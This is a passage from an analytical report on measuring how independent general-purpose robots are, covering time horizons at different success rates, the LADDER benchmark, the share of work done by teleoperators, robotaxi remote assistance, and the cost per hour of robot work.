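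Figure's dishwasher demonstration is much shorter but much closer to a long task, because its steps depend on one another. The robot cannot stack a bowl that it has left in the rack, for example. *Introducing Helix 02* describes a humanoid that walks to a dishwasher, unloads it, carries the dishes across a full-sized kitchen, stacks them in cabinets, then reloads the machine and starts it. The robot completed 61 actions in the right order in four minutes, with no resets or human intervention. When both hands were full, it closed a drawer with its hip.

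The robot took four minutes, but a time horizon is based on how long a person would take. If the robot took three times as long as a person would, the job would count as 80 seconds long. Figure gives no success rate over repeated attempts and does not say whether the robot had practiced in that kitchen. Even if the video shows Figure's only attempt, one success in one trial is compatible with a true success rate as low as 5%.

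If a task requires a chain of 61 actions that are equally hard and independent, a robot would need to get each one right 98.9% of the time to finish half of its attempts, and 99.8% of the time to finish 90% of them.

### What a horizon becomes at higher reliability

The same arithmetic works with time in place of actions. Suppose a robot is equally likely to make a fatal mistake in every minute of work. Its chance of finishing a task of length t then falls by half with each additional h:

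p(t) = 2^(−t/h)

This is the rule for radioactive decay, with the 50% horizon as the half-life. METR credits the researcher Toby Ord with observing that success should follow this exponential curve, rather than a logistic one, if a task consists of many steps that must all succeed. Solving for t gives t = h × log₂(1/p), the length of task a robot can finish at success rate p. For a robot with a 60-minute horizon at 50%, the 80% horizon is 60 × 0.322, or about 19 minutes.

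METR's software results from early 2025 were slightly less encouraging. Epoch AI pointed out that a horizon of one hour at 50% success shrank to about 15 minutes at 80%, and that extending the curve would put it under a minute at 99%. On that curve, the odds of failure are proportional to the length of the task.

| Required success rate | Longest task, constant failure rate | Longest task, METR's early 2025 curve |
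|---|---|---|
| 50% | 60 minutes | 60 minutes |
| 80% | 19 minutes | 15 minutes |
| 90% | 9 minutes | 7 minutes |
| 95% | 4 minutes | 3 minutes |
| 99% | 52 seconds | 36 seconds |
| 99.9% | 5 seconds | 4 seconds |

The lower rows are extrapolations. METR does not report a 99% horizon because measuring it would take many more tasks, most of them very short, and a few faulty tasks could change the estimate.

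The two curves nearly agree on short tasks but diverge on long ones. For a ten-hour task, ten times the horizon, a constant failure rate gives a success rate of 0.1%, while the logistic curve gives 9%. This is probably because tasks of the same length vary in difficulty. Some ten-hour jobs are tedious but easy, and a system that can do them will often finish. A constant failure rate is therefore the more natural model for one robot repeating one job, and the logistic curve is the more natural model for a robot with a wide range of jobs.

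The length of task a robot finishes 50% of the time is little help in deciding whether its owner can leave the room, because a robot that stops halfway through cooking may leave a burner on.

### From one object to ten

*LADDER* (2026) presents a benchmark that tests how success falls as tasks get longer, while keeping most other things fixed. A simulated robot arm must put named objects in named places on a tabletop, such as a carrot on a plate. Each placement is one subgoal. Most of the longer tasks keep every placement of a shorter task in the same scene and add more, up to ten. The objects stay the same size, so they do not become harder to grasp. The researchers tested ten systems on 145 tasks, with 2,024 attempts per system.

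The simplest system is a vision-language-action model (π0.5 on some of the tasks) that receives the whole instruction at once. The researchers did not fine-tune the models on the test tasks, so they had to combine skills learned separately.

A planner can split the instruction into single placements. In the best version the researchers built around these policies, a vision-language model lists the placements and the policy attempts the first one. After the gripper closes and reopens, the vision-language model checks a camera image to see whether the object is in place. If it is, the robot moves on to the next item, and if not, it tries again. For comparison, the researchers also ran a version with a perfect check, which reads every object's true position from the simulator.

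Two other systems do not use a learned movement policy. In PSP-Agent, a vision-language model calls ready-made commands such as "pick" and "place", and depth measurements show whether each one worked. In GPT-Policy, OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra chooses one small movement or measurement at a time and receives a new camera image after each.

| System | One object | Two | Five | Ten |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Policy alone, given the whole instruction | 85.4% | 26.9% | 0.0% | 1.5% |
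| Policy with planner and camera check | 80.2% | 58.4% | 8.3% | 2.9% |
| Policy with planner and perfect check | 80.2% | 64.7% | 11.1% | 2.9% |
| PSP-Agent | 80.2% | 71.5% | 27.3% | 8.1% |
| GPT-Policy | 89.6% | 86.4% | 51.9% | 39.0% |
| Independent steps at 80.2% each | 80.2% | 64.3% | 33.2% | 11.0% |

The last row shows the completion rates that a constant failure rate would predict. The system with a camera check falls slightly below them at two objects and far below at five, where it finishes 8.3% of tasks instead of 33%. The comparison is approximate because the table pools three simulators in proportions that change with task length. But the gap is even wider in the largest simulator, where the same system placed a single object 89.6% of the time. If placements were independent, it would complete 58% of five-object tasks at that rate, but it completed 10.7%.

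GPT-Policy behaves very differently. If it placed each object independently at its single-object success rate, it would complete about 80%, 58% and 33% of tasks with two, five and ten objects. It completed 86%, 52% and 39%, so its failure rate per object does not keep rising as tasks get longer. The three systems in the middle of the table would tie on a test of placing one object, but PSP-Agent completes more than three times as many five-object tasks as the policy with a camera check.

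### Why chains break early

When the policy works alone, much of the difficulty comes from the instruction. These models learned from short demonstrations of one action each, so an instruction that names two objects already differs from their training data. On instructions such as "put everything except the eggplant on the plate", the success rate was 0.6%. Splitting these instructions into single placements and checking each one raised the rate to 39%.

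Splitting an instruction into steps means the robot has to detect when each step is finished. Planners that moved on without checking left a third or more of all placements unfinished and never returned to them. With a camera check, that share fell to 3.4%. Gemini 3.7 Flash, the model that did the checking, correctly recognized 96.6% of unfinished placements but only 59.4% of finished ones. If the check misses that a carrot is already on the plate, the robot will reach for it again and may knock it off.

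Better checking would not help these policies much. Even with perfect knowledge of every object's position, success at five objects was only 11.1%. The remaining failures come from the policy's own clumsiness, which does more harm in a chain because the robot keeps retrying the object it cannot grasp while time runs out for the others. A longer time limit would add little, since half of the failed attempts made no further progress after the first 28% of the limit, often because the arm was moving aimlessly near its target.

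Average success rates also hide a robot's weakest skill. A robot might place four kinds of object 95% of the time and a fifth kind only 40% of the time. Its average across the five kinds is 84%, which would imply a 42% chance of placing five objects in a row. If the five include one of each kind, the actual chance is 33%. A longer job is more likely to include something the robot does badly, and household jobs include many such things.

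### What planners recover on real robots

The ranking was the same on real arms, though with fewer attempts. On a small arm called the WidowX, the policy alone completed 1.2% of tasks with two or three objects, the version with a camera check 31%, and PSP-Agent 76%. PSP-Agent had to estimate depth from camera images in these tests, so its advantage does not depend on the exact depth measurements it had in simulation.

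The evidence is weaker for longer chains. *LADDER* reports that PSP-Agent succeeded in three of 12 attempts on the one real task with five objects. The researchers disclose that they ran this task twice, recorded no reason for the repeat, and excluded the first run from the result. All 12 attempts in that run failed, so counting both runs lowers the success rate from 25% to 12.5%.

GPT-Policy ran only in simulation, where the world pauses while the model computes its next action. It called GPT-6 Astra about 40 to 70 times per attempt. In a real kitchen, a pan would keep heating during each call. Computing cost about $6.49 per completed task, compared with $0.33 for PSP-Agent.

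Google DeepMind researchers reached similar conclusions with their own robot models. *What Matters in Orchestrating Robot Policies* (Hu, Shridhar and colleagues, 2026) tested five long tasks in simulation, with 200 attempts each. The policy alone succeeded 25% of the time, a simple planner raised this to 41%, and the best design reached 67%. On short tasks, the simple planner made no difference and the best design added only nine percentage points, so most of the benefit was in completing a long sequence of steps.

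The planner reached 67% with help from simulator data on which objects were touching and notes from ten practice runs of the same task. In five trials of three fruits each on a real two-armed robot, without the simulator data, the best design put 12 of 15 fruits on plates of the matching color, compared with 9 for the simple planner and 3 for the policy alone. If the placements were independent, a success rate of 12 in 15 would mean that all three fruits were placed correctly in only about half of trials.

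Hu and colleagues fine-tuned the robot policy π0.5 on a single instruction, then used a planner to direct it. Success on multi-step tasks dropped from 73% to 32%, because the policy had become worse at following any other instruction. Fine-tuning this narrow can leave a policy too inflexible for a planner to combine short tasks into longer ones.

Adding a planner can also make a robot perform worse. The AI developer Anthropic tested language models as supervisors of a robot policy and found that the combination usually did worse than the policy alone, although the best recent models closed most of the gap. They gave a net benefit on tasks that the policy could not do by itself. The LADDER results show the same tradeoff on a small scale. Adding a planner and a camera check lowered success with one object from 85% to 80% but more than doubled it with two.

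All of these tests involve picking things up and putting them down on a table. The dishwasher job is many times longer and includes walking, opening doors and operating a machine. Figure's toy-tidying robot, fine-tuned for that chore, made all 13 to 15 placements in 40% of its trials in unfamiliar homes. Training on a specific job can therefore enable a robot to complete a fairly long sequence of steps, but robots still tend to fail after a few steps when they have to combine separate skills.

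### Self-driving and robot arms in METR's 2025 study

The closest thing to a time horizon for physical work is more than a year old. In July 2025, METR extended its method from software to other fields, using existing test results instead of new experiments. Horizons for math, science questions and programming were roughly 50 to 200 minutes and doubled every two to six months. Horizons for operating a computer through its screen were 40 to 100 times shorter but grew at a similar pace.

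Self-driving was the only field with real-world physical data. METR used crowdsourced records of how far Teslas drove between disengagements, the moments when the driver takes over from the software. It converted miles to time by assuming 30 miles per hour in cities and 60 on highways, then multiplied the average time by ln 2, or about 0.69. This last step again assumes a constant failure rate, under which a car that averages 100 minutes between failures has a 50% chance of lasting 69 minutes.

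By this estimate, Tesla's horizon doubled about every 20 months. METR noted that drivers may use the software only where they expect it to work, and that Waymo was probably far ahead of Tesla. The definition of a task is also loose, since an hour of highway driving is more like an hour of sorting parcels than an hour of debugging. A driver's takeover counts as human help, so the horizon depends partly on how cautious the drivers are.

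Household robots would need about six doublings to go from a one-minute horizon to a one-hour horizon. That would take ten years at Tesla's pace, but two years at one doubling every four months, the pace METR saw in software in 2024. No good data show which pace is closer for robots.

METR also looked at RLBench, a set of simulated tasks for a robot arm. As a substitute for the time a person would take, METR used the length of the demonstrations, although these show the arm doing the task rather than a person using their hands. METR did not have success rates for individual tasks and listed them among the data it most wanted, to check whether longer tasks were harder. Without that check, a time horizon in minutes would depend largely on an assumption about how quickly success falls as tasks get longer.

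### What a physical time horizon would need

Nobody appears to have published a newer time horizon for general-purpose robots, and LADDER allows only a rough guess. GPT-Policy's success rate falls to 50% at between five and six objects. If a person takes two or three seconds to place each one, its horizon is around 10 to 20 seconds of human work. By May 2026, METR was warning that its software tasks could not reliably measure horizons above 16 hours, which is thousands of times longer. But the robot figure covers one system on one kind of task, and a company's fine-tuned robot could do far better on the chores it was tuned for.

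A proper estimate would start with timing people as they do the same tasks with their own hands. METR's testers start each task with little background, like a new hire. The equivalent in a home would be someone who has never been in that kitchen and has to find the plates. The tasks would have to range from a few seconds to several hours and consist of steps that depend on one another.

The time a task takes a person may not predict how difficult it is for a robot. A person turns a key in about two seconds, but Rivière and Denain found robots about five times slower at it, with no evidence that they could handle an unfamiliar lock. Delivery robots, however, already make trips through several cities that would take a person many minutes on foot. Plotting both kinds of task on a single curve might make robots appear to do better at longer tasks. METR had a milder form of this problem with questions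 about videos, where the length of the video hardly affected success, and dropped the time horizon for that field. An estimate for physical tasks would probably need one time horizon for getting around and another for handling objects.

The number of attempts needed is a practical obstacle. METR's software evaluations involve about 1,000 runs, which can in principle be finished in a day because many can run at once. At an average of 20 minutes each, 1,000 robot runs would take over 330 hours of robot time, and someone has to put the room back in order after each one. Longer tasks take the most time and work to repeat, so the part of the curve that matters most would have the fewest data points.

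The scoring would have to be stricter than in most company demonstrations. The robot should be free to correct its own mistakes, but the run should end if anyone touches the robot, performs a reset, gives a spoken hint or swaps in another robot. The clock should keep running while the model computes its next action. The same trained policy should attempt every task, because success by a set of specialized policies would not show that any one of them is general.

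## How much of the work is done or rescued by people

A test of how long a robot can work alone has to end when a person helps, but in paid work the robot carries on afterward, and the customer may not know that anyone helped. The most direct measure of this help is the share of teleoperated hours, which is the time people spend controlling the robot remotely divided by its total working time. If people control a robot for 24 minutes of an eight-hour shift, the share is 5%.

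### Hours, calls and headcount

Two robots can have the same share and still be very different to run.

| In an eight-hour shift | Robot A | Robot B |
|---|---|---|
| Takeovers | 2, of 12 minutes each | 24, of 1 minute each |
| Share of teleoperated hours | 5% | 5% |
| Interventions per hour | 0.25 | 3 |
| Average time between assists | 228 minutes | 19 minutes |

The share of time that people spend helping a robot is the number of interventions per hour multiplied by their average length in hours. Robot A may have one job it can't do, which its owner could take off the list. Robot B gets stuck every 19 minutes, so somebody has to be ready to help all day. Time between assists is therefore a better guide than the share to whether people can leave a robot alone.

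The number of robots per operator measures staffing. If each robot needs help 5% of the time, one person could in theory serve 20 robots, but some requests for help will overlap. If the robots need help independently of one another, two or more of the 20 will need it at the same moment about 26% of the time. With ten robots, that falls to about 9%, but the operator is then idle for half the shift.

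Monitoring robots also takes up people's time. In *Teleoperation-as-a-Service (TaaS)*, the roboticist Xue (2025) imagines one remote supervisor who monitors three to five home robots and takes over when, for instance, the biggest pot won't fit in the dishwasher. That works out to 12 to 20 minutes of human labor per robot-hour, even on a day when no robot needs help.

A person can also help without taking control. Chowdhury's ABI Research note, *Teleoperation Minimizes Risk for Physical AI Ventures* (2025), separates teleoperation from telecommand, in which a person gives occasional directions and the robot handles part of the work itself. If an operator points out the right mug on a screen, the share of teleoperated hours doesn't include that help, even though the robot might have stood still without it. A fuller measure is operator-hours per robot-hour, which counts the time operators spend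 controlling robots, advising them, watching them and waiting for calls.

### Work for the customer and work for the training data

Some teleoperation serves a customer, and some only produces examples for training. Suppose a company has 100 robots. People control 20 of them all day in a data-collection center full of mock kitchens, and the other 80 work for customers and are under human control 2% of the time. The share for the whole fleet is 21.6%, but readers can learn almost nothing about the service from that figure. A company could also relabel its rescues of customers' robots as data collection, which would make the service look more independent than it is. The simplest rule is to count an hour as service if a customer was relying on the result, regardless of how the company uses the recording.

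The rule is necessary because the two purposes often coincide. In Xue's scheme, each takeover automatically starts a recording and marks it as a valuable example. Embodied AI (2026), a Swiss company, describes the same combination for AIR, the factory humanoid it unveiled in November. A human operator controls the robot at the start of every job, so it is productive from the first shift. The company trains its model on the recordings until the robot can do the job itself, typically within a month, and the operator then stays on hand for anything new.

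If a robot needs more human help at the start of each job, the share of its work done by people depends heavily on how often its job changes. Suppose an operator does all the work for the first month of each job and 2% of it afterward. If the factory gives the robot a new job every three months, the operator's average share is about 35%. With one new job a year it is about 10%, and if the job never changes it approaches 2%. The robot with the narrowest work has the lowest share, so a low figure is weak evidence that a robot is no longer confined to narrow work unless the company also reports how many different jobs it did.

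### What an operator costs

The labor cost follows directly from the staffing:

human cost per robot-hour = operator's hourly wage × operator-hours per robot-hour

At a wage of $20 an hour, with no allowance for equipment, managers or benefits, it works out as follows.

| Operator-hours per robot-hour | Cost per robot-hour | Month at 2 hours a day | Month at 20 hours a day |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100% | $20.00 | $1,200 | $12,000 |
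| 10% | $2.00 | $120 | $1,200 |
| 1% | $0.20 | $12 | $120 |

The $499 monthly subscription for 1X's home robot NEO would buy about 25 hours of an operator's time at this wage, with nothing left to cover the cost of the robot. Sacra's *Human Intervention Powers Humanoid Autonomy* reports that the humanoid maker Foundation thinks full teleoperation does not scale in factories, because one robot working three shifts can require three operators. Foundation plans for people to step in only on unusual cases.

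Cost per hour still makes a slow robot look better than it is. If a robot takes k times as long as a person and needs h operator-hours per hour it works, each job uses h × k times as much labor as doing it by hand. A robot that takes five times as long saves labor only if h is below 20%, and one that takes ten times as long only if h is below 10%. Rivière and Denain put most robots between three and ten times slower than people, so for many of them a seemingly small share of operator time would cancel the entire labor saving.

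A fully teleoperated robot that is slower than a person always uses more labor than the person would. It can still make sense if the place is dangerous or the operator earns much less than a local worker. Chowdhury mentions workers in the Philippines who controlled robots in a Japanese shop. In that case the saving comes from the difference in wages, not from a better control policy.

### What robot makers disclose

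No maker of general-purpose robots appears to have published a share of teleoperated hours for a fleet at work.

1X is open about using human operators. Its product page, *NEO*, describes the robot as working "autonomously by default", with expert sessions for chores it doesn't know. According to *Žehlení, zalévání i úklid*, a Czech article published by SMARTmania in November 2026, the expert is a 1X employee in the United States who controls the robot with a virtual-reality headset. The owner books a time and approves the connection by voice or phone, and the rings at the robot's ears change color while the expert is connected. Since every session has a clear beginning and end, 1X should be able to calculate easily what share of the work is done by operators.

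Owners' reports would be a useful check, but there don't seem to be any yet. 1X (2026) announced in April that robots from its new California factory were going to its own laboratory and to internal home testing, and that it planned to ship the first ones to customers later in the year. In October, Market Business News still described 1X's NEO robot as on pre-order, and a month later SMARTmania wrote about the first owners in the future tense.

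Until owners have robots, the best outside evidence is early press coverage. According to BGR's *Your Future Robot Companion Might Actually Be A Human Stranger*, NEO probably could not do a task longer than about 30 seconds on its own. SMARTmania reports that in one of the first trials for journalists, a person controlled the robot as it took over a minute to fetch a bottle of water from the refrigerator, took two minutes to fold one piece of clothing, and nearly fell while closing a dishwasher.

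NEO's eventual share of teleoperated hours will need careful interpretation because the owner decides when an expert connects. Owners who don't want a stranger looking around their kitchen will book fewer sessions, which will lower the share even if the robot hasn't improved. 1X will also block cooking completely at first, which keeps the robot's work narrow without adding teleoperated hours. Owners can drive NEO themselves with a phone app and a headset, and those hours should count toward the share even though nobody pays for them.

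The evidence on Loki Robotics is harder to interpret. The company reports that many unusual cases needed teleoperation during six months of cleaning shifts, which suggests that the robot mostly works alone. But *Loki Robotics*, a short research note by Boyer (2026), describes the service as commercial cleaning "via tele-operated robotics". Either description could be accurate whether operators control the robot for 10% or 60% of its hours, and Loki has not published a figure. Rivière and Denain estimated that the robot was about ten times slower than a person at taking out trash, so operators would have to control it for less than 10% of its hours on that job for it to save any labor.

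Weave Robotics, which makes laundry-folding robots, does not appear to have published a ratio either. Rivière and Denain write that Amazon's warehouse arm Vulcan calls for a person in rare cases, but they give no rate.

Other companies claim no human help. Figure said nobody remotely controlled its humanoids during their 200 hours of parcel sorting, and DYNA reported no interventions in 24 hours of folding napkins. The Chinese carmaker XPENG says its humanoid IRON runs its model on board with no remote operator (Holden, 2026, *XPENG IRON Humanoid Robot Heads to Mass Production in January*). IRON will first work in XPENG's own stores.

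A robot that needed no interventions during a test may still need some over a longer period. As with failures, the highest rate consistent with no interventions in T hours, at 95% confidence, is about 3/T per hour. DYNA's run rules out more than about one intervention every eight hours, and 200 hours without one would rule out more than about one every 67 hours. These limits apply only to napkins and parcels. Figure's 56% success rate in homes is more informative on this point because it includes no chores in which a person stepped in for safety.

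### Robotaxis as a precedent

Driverless taxis have been in paid service for years, and their records of human help are better than those of household robots, though still poor. Waymo's *Advice, not control* (2026) gives the most useful figures. As of February 17, the company had about 70 remote assistance agents on duty at any time for a fleet of 3,000 cars. The fleet provided more than 400,000 rides and drove over four million miles a week.

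That is one agent for every 43 cars, but many of those cars are parked or charging at any given moment, so comparing hours gives a better estimate. Seventy agents on duty around the clock work 11,760 hours a week, or one hour for every 340 miles and less than two minutes per ride. Assuming an average speed of 20 miles per hour, the cars drive about 200,000 hours a week. That is about 6 agent-hours per 100 driving hours, or one agent for every 17 moving cars. At $20 an hour, the agents would cost $1.18 per driving hour, or around 59 cents a ride.

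By September, Waymo had grown to about 4,000 cars and more than 500,000 paid rides a week, according to Infobae's *Los carros Waymo sin conductor de Google lograron 82% menos accidentes* (2026). The company does not appear to have updated its count of agents. A second count would show whether human help grows more slowly than the service.

The 6% is time on duty. By Waymo's own account, none of it is remote driving, so its share of teleoperated hours is zero even though it keeps 70 people on duty day and night. Its agents answer specific requests from the car and do not monitor it continuously, and the car can reject their advice. Interaksyon's *Waymo defends use of remote assistance workers in US robotaxi operations*, a Reuters report, adds that some American staff can prompt a stopped car to move forward at 2 miles per hour but have done so only in training.

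Advice from remote staff can matter as much as direct control. *Remote Back Seat Operators* (2026), a report by the Office of Senator Edward J. Markey, describes a federal investigation which found that a Waymo car illegally passed a school bus with its stop sign out after relying on incorrect information from a remote assistant. The senator's office asked seven self-driving companies how often their remote staff help, and all seven refused to answer. One of them was Tesla, whose staff can take over a car and drive it at up to 10 miles per hour.

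The same report lists delays of roughly 100 to 300 milliseconds between cars and remote staff, and cites research suggesting that 300 milliseconds can make remote driving dangerous. Delay probably matters less when remote staff only give advice, since a stopped car can wait to be told which lane is closed. A home robot can likewise wait to be told which drawer the forks belong in, but a remote operator trying to catch a sliding glass through the robot would be too late.

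### Why disengagement counts were hard to compare

Until April 2026, California required companies testing self-driving cars to report disengagements every year. According to the California State Assembly's *Overview of the Department of Motor Vehicle’s April 2026 Autonomous Vehicle Regulations* (2026), a disengagement was a deactivation of the autonomous mode after the technology failed, or when safety required the test driver to take over immediately. In a car with no driver, it was a deactivation that safety required. Miles per disengagement seems to be a simple measure of independence.

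As with Tesla's disengagements, the count depended partly on how cautious the driver was. California DMV's *Final Statement of Reasons* (2026) explains that companies had to report every deactivation, including routine and precautionary ones, and that the reports gave no "meaningful safety insights". A company that told its test drivers to take over early would look worse than one that told them to wait. The type of road also mattered, because an empty highway presents fewer difficulties per mile than downtown San Francisco.

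The reports also omitted much of the driving. Companies had to count only cars under a testing permit, which drove just over nine million miles in the year to November 2025. Companies with a permit for commercial deployment did not have to report disengagements, so the figures did not cover the paid service that people most wanted to know about. A car that stops, gets advice from a remote assistant and drives on has not left autonomous mode, so this does not count as a disengagement. A company could therefore replace test drivers with remote assistants and report far fewer disengagements, even if its cars needed help just as often.

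Under the new rules, companies report a narrower set of events. They must report each time a test driver takes over because a malfunction prevents the system from driving reliably. They must also report immobilizations, in which a driverless car stops in an active traffic lane and cannot continue until someone retrieves it or drives it, in person or remotely. Each immobilization report must state how long the car was stopped, what the company tried first, and whether several of its cars stopped at once. Immobilizations must be reported in commercial service as well as testing.

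Immobilizations would be a good model for household and factory robots. It is much easier to count consistently how often a robot stops partway through a job and cannot continue until a person moves it than how often a person feels the need to step in. However, the rules do not count a stop as an immobilization if a remote assistant resolves it with advice alone.

Staffing also depends on how many robots need help at once. The earlier calculation of overlapping calls assumed that robots get stuck independently, but an outage, a faulty update or a new type of package can stop many of them together. In December 2025, for example, Waymo cars stopped in the streets of San Francisco when a power outage turned off traffic signals. A company that staffs for the average hour will have far too few operators when this happens.

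A vehicle that needs little human help can still be confined to certain roads. California banned Waymo's driverless cars from its freeways in November 2026 after they repeatedly entered active construction zones, and the company suspended commercial freeway trips in all its markets, according to Сега's *Waymo спря безпилотните таксита след инциденти* (2026).

### A robot can do what its driver can do

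A high share of teleoperated hours is evidence that a robot's policy is confined to narrow work, but not that the robot itself is. If people drive a home robot 100% of the time, its policy does nothing, yet the robot can still load a dishwasher, iron clothes and mix cleaning chemicals in one day if its driver chooses.

Assessors can easily overlook remote operation in a safety case. Even if the policy cannot open a bottle of cleaning fluid, an operator with a headset may manage it on the first day, without any software update. The assessor has to consider everything the policy can do and everything an operator could make the robot do, including an owner who connects from a phone. If the maker wants to exclude some of these actions, it needs a restriction that also applies to operators.

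A robot does not gain all the abilities of the person operating it remotely. Rudin (2026), in *How to avoid the teleoperation trap in robotics development*, points out that operators cannot feel what they touch or judge depth reliably, so they move slowly and overcorrect. Rudin has a commercial interest in this criticism, as the head of Flexion, which trains robots in simulation and competes with companies that rely on teleoperation, but the slow NEO trial is consistent with it.

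Teleoperation can also mislead an audience about what a robot's model can do. According to SMARTmania, Optimus humanoids poured drinks and chatted with guests at a Tesla event in October 2024 while people remotely controlled some of their actions, which Elon Musk did not mention on stage. The demonstration was fair evidence of what the robot's arms and hands could do, but very little evidence of what its model could do.

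Records of teleoperated work could help predict which chores robots will soon do alone. 1X uses expert sessions to train NEO's model, so a chore that experts perform often this year is a good candidate for NEO to do alone next year. If a maker published a list of such chores, even without saying what share of the work is teleoperated, assessors would have some warning of which hazards to consider next.

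### Operators who stay after the robot stops needing them

A high share may also exaggerate how much help the robot needs, because companies have other reasons to keep operators. Chowdhury argues that teleoperation may become a permanent part of complex robots and advises companies to sell it as a guarantee of safety and working time. When an operator is in charge, a person is responsible for any accident, which may be simpler for insurers and courts. Operators also produce training data, and a company that wants more may have them do chores the robot could already do.

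California law requires that a remote human operator be able to immobilize a driverless car, so a robotaxi company there will need some staff however well its cars drive. Pixel Envy's *Autonomous Car Companies Will Not Tell U.S. Senator* quotes a Wired report in which experts describe remote assistants as a backstop for cars that will keep encountering new situations indefinitely.

Companies can keep operators on duty for legal reasons, so the share of work that involves people can stay high for years after robots are able to work without them. This affects paid time on duty much more than actual rescues. An operator kept for legal reasons can sit through a shift without touching the controls, but if the robot requests help 30 times in that shift, liability does not explain the requests. Companies should therefore report robots' requests for help separately from the takeovers that operators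 start on their own.

A company could test how much its robot depends on operators by randomly selecting shifts in which they may stop the robot in an emergency but not help it in any other way. If the robot finishes 95% of its jobs with help available and 94% without, it rarely needs their help to finish a job. If it finishes only 60% without help, it depends on them. Rudin demands that companies show data on whether their dependence on people falls over time, but no such data seem to be public for any general-purpose robot.

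Software may eventually take over some of the operator's work. Anthropic found that newer language models are better at recognizing when a robot policy's next action will fail, which is much of what a remote supervisor watches for. If a model took over that role, the share of work done by people could fall sharply even if the policy itself did not improve. This would still be progress toward ending effective narrowness, because the claim concerns the whole robot, which can rely on a software supervisor but not a human one.

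## What a robot costs and what a new task costs

A robot that works without human help can still be confined to one job if teaching it a second costs too much. Discussions of robot prices often fail to distinguish three costs. The first is the price of the machine. The second is the cost of an hour of useful work, which depends on the machine's price, lifespan, working hours and speed. The third is the cost of adding a task, which includes collecting examples, training the policy, testing it and assessing the new risks.

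The cost of teaching a robot a new task determines how many different jobs it does, so it affects how narrow the robot's work is in practice more directly than the purchase price or hourly cost, which mostly determine how many robots people buy. If a robot costs $4,000 but each new chore costs $20,000 to teach, its owner will teach it very little.

### Prices in late 2026

| Robot | Latest price found | Date | What the price covers |
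|---|---|---|---|
| Noetix Bumi | 9,998 yuan (about $1,500) | June 2026 | Consumer model |
| Unitree R1 | 29,900 yuan (about $4,400) | June 2026 | Starting price in China |
| Unitree G1 | $13,500 | October 2026 | Starting price |
| 1X NEO | $20,000, or $499 a month | October–November 2026 | Pre-order price |
| Unitree H2 | $29,900 | October 2026 | List price, full-size robot |
| Figure 03 | $130,000 | February 2026 | Outside estimate |

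The price of the Bumi comes from ECNS's *Humanoid robots enter mass market* (2026). Xinhua's *Unitree makes humanoid robots more affordable* (2026) reports that the Chinese maker Unitree cut the R1's starting price from 39,900 yuan. The G1's starting price comes from *Unitree G1 — самый продаваемый человекоподобный роботом в мире (по версии самой Unitree)* (2026), and the prices of the H2 and NEO come from *Media Monitor* (2026). In November, SMARTmania put NEO at about 435,000 Czech koruna to buy, or 11,000 a month, which matches the dollar prices. The price given for Figure 03 comes from Rivière and Denain, as Figure does not appear to have published one.

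A robot's starting price can be much lower than the cost of one a developer can use. Investor.bg's *Китайски конкурент на Tesla при хуманоидните роботи търси глобално разширяване*, which relays a Bloomberg report from April, gives about $8,150 for an R1 with import duties and $6,800 for a simpler version, when the most basic R1 was listed at $4,900. Developers may also be unable to program the cheapest models. According to the newsletter Understanding Robots, the programmable "EDU" versions of Unitree's legged robots can cost three to four times as much. That ratio would put a programmable G1 at $40,000 to $54,000, although the research firm SemiAnalysis estimates that Unitree has cut its price before tax from over $50,000 to $27,300.

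Unitree's *招股说明書* (2026), the prospectus for its stock market listing, gives the average price that customers actually paid for its humanoids.

| Year | Humanoids sold | Average price |
|---|---|---|
| 2023 | 5 | 593,400 yuan |
| 2024 | 412 | 260,400 yuan |
| 2025 | 5,215 | 166,400 yuan (about $24,000) |

The average price fell 72% in two years, but this overstates how much cheaper a given robot became. All five robots sold in 2023 were full-size H1s. In 2024 Unitree introduced the smaller G1, which is about 127 centimeters tall and weighs about 35 kilograms. The 36% drop from 2024 to 2025 is a better guide, though the mix of models changed then too. Over the same two years, the average price of Unitree's four-legged robots, an older product line, fell 21%.

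Unitree could probably cut its prices further. ECNS reports that the company spent an average of 62,200 yuan to produce a humanoid in the first three quarters of 2025 and sold them for an average of about 167,000 yuan. Production costs had fallen by only 15% since 2023, so cheaper manufacturing explains little of the fall in price.

### The cost of an hour of useful work

A buyer who wants work done needs to know what the robot costs for each hour of human work it replaces:

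c = k × (P / L + U) / (365 × H)

Here P is the price, L the service life in years, U the yearly cost of upkeep and H the hours the robot works each day. Again, k is the time the robot takes divided by the time a person takes for the same work.

Service life and upkeep are the hardest values to estimate. *Humanoid robots 2026* (2026), by the consultancy Roland Berger, describes long-term durability as unproven at scale. The examples below assume that every robot lasts three years and that annual upkeep costs 20% of the robot's price. They leave out electricity and the wages of any remote operators.

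| Example | Price | Hours a day | Time taken, compared with a person | Cost per running hour | Cost per hour of human work replaced |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Home robot | $20,000 | 2 | 5 times | $14.61 | $73 |
| Same robot at half the price | $10,000 | 2 | 5 times | $7.31 | $37 |
| Same robot, busy all day | $20,000 | 20 | 5 times | $1.46 | $7 |
| Busy and faster | $20,000 | 20 | 2 times | $1.46 | $3 |
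| Cheap, slow and little used | $13,500 | 2 | 10 times | $9.86 | $99 |
| Expensive, fast and busy | $130,000 | 20 | 2 times | $9.50 | $19 |

The last two rows show that the purchase price can be misleading. The $130,000 robot costs almost ten times as much to buy as the $13,500 one, but it does the same work for a fifth of the cost. Halving the home robot's price saves exactly as much as doubling its speed, and raising its workload from two hours a day to 20 saves far more than either.

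Battery life would make it hard for a single humanoid to work 20 hours a day. The G1 runs for about two hours on a charge, so if each charge took an hour, it could work at most 16 hours a day. Roland Berger gives a range of two to eight hours per charge for current humanoids. Unitree advertises about eight hours for its new H2-X, but *Media Monitor* notes that the caption in the company's video describes this as standing time.

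Heavy use also wears a robot out. Roland Berger reports that advanced robotic hands last less than a year in high-volume use. A robot that works 20 hours a day for three years runs for 21,900 hours. If the $20,000 robot wore out after 5,000 hours, it would last about eight months at that rate. Its price alone would come to $4 per running hour, or $20 per hour of human work at a fifth of human speed. Running it for more hours a day would not reduce that cost, so the buyer would do better with a robot that lasts longer.

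Failures raise the cost further. If the home robot in the first row finished only 56% of its jobs, the rate Figure measured in unfamiliar homes, each hour of completed work would cost about $130 instead of $73. This estimate excludes the labor of cleaning up after failed jobs, such as picking up dropped towels.

Roland Berger projects a much lower figure of about $2 per operating hour, alongside prices of $20,000 to $30,000 for an advanced humanoid in 2035. No robot has achieved that hourly figure. Under the assumptions used here, a $25,000 robot would have to run for about 18 hours a day to reach $2 an hour, and if it took three times as long as a person, it would still cost $6 to do an hour of human work. The projected price also includes "all training costs", so the calculation assumes that teaching new tasks will be cheap. Whether it will be is the main thing a buyer would want to know.

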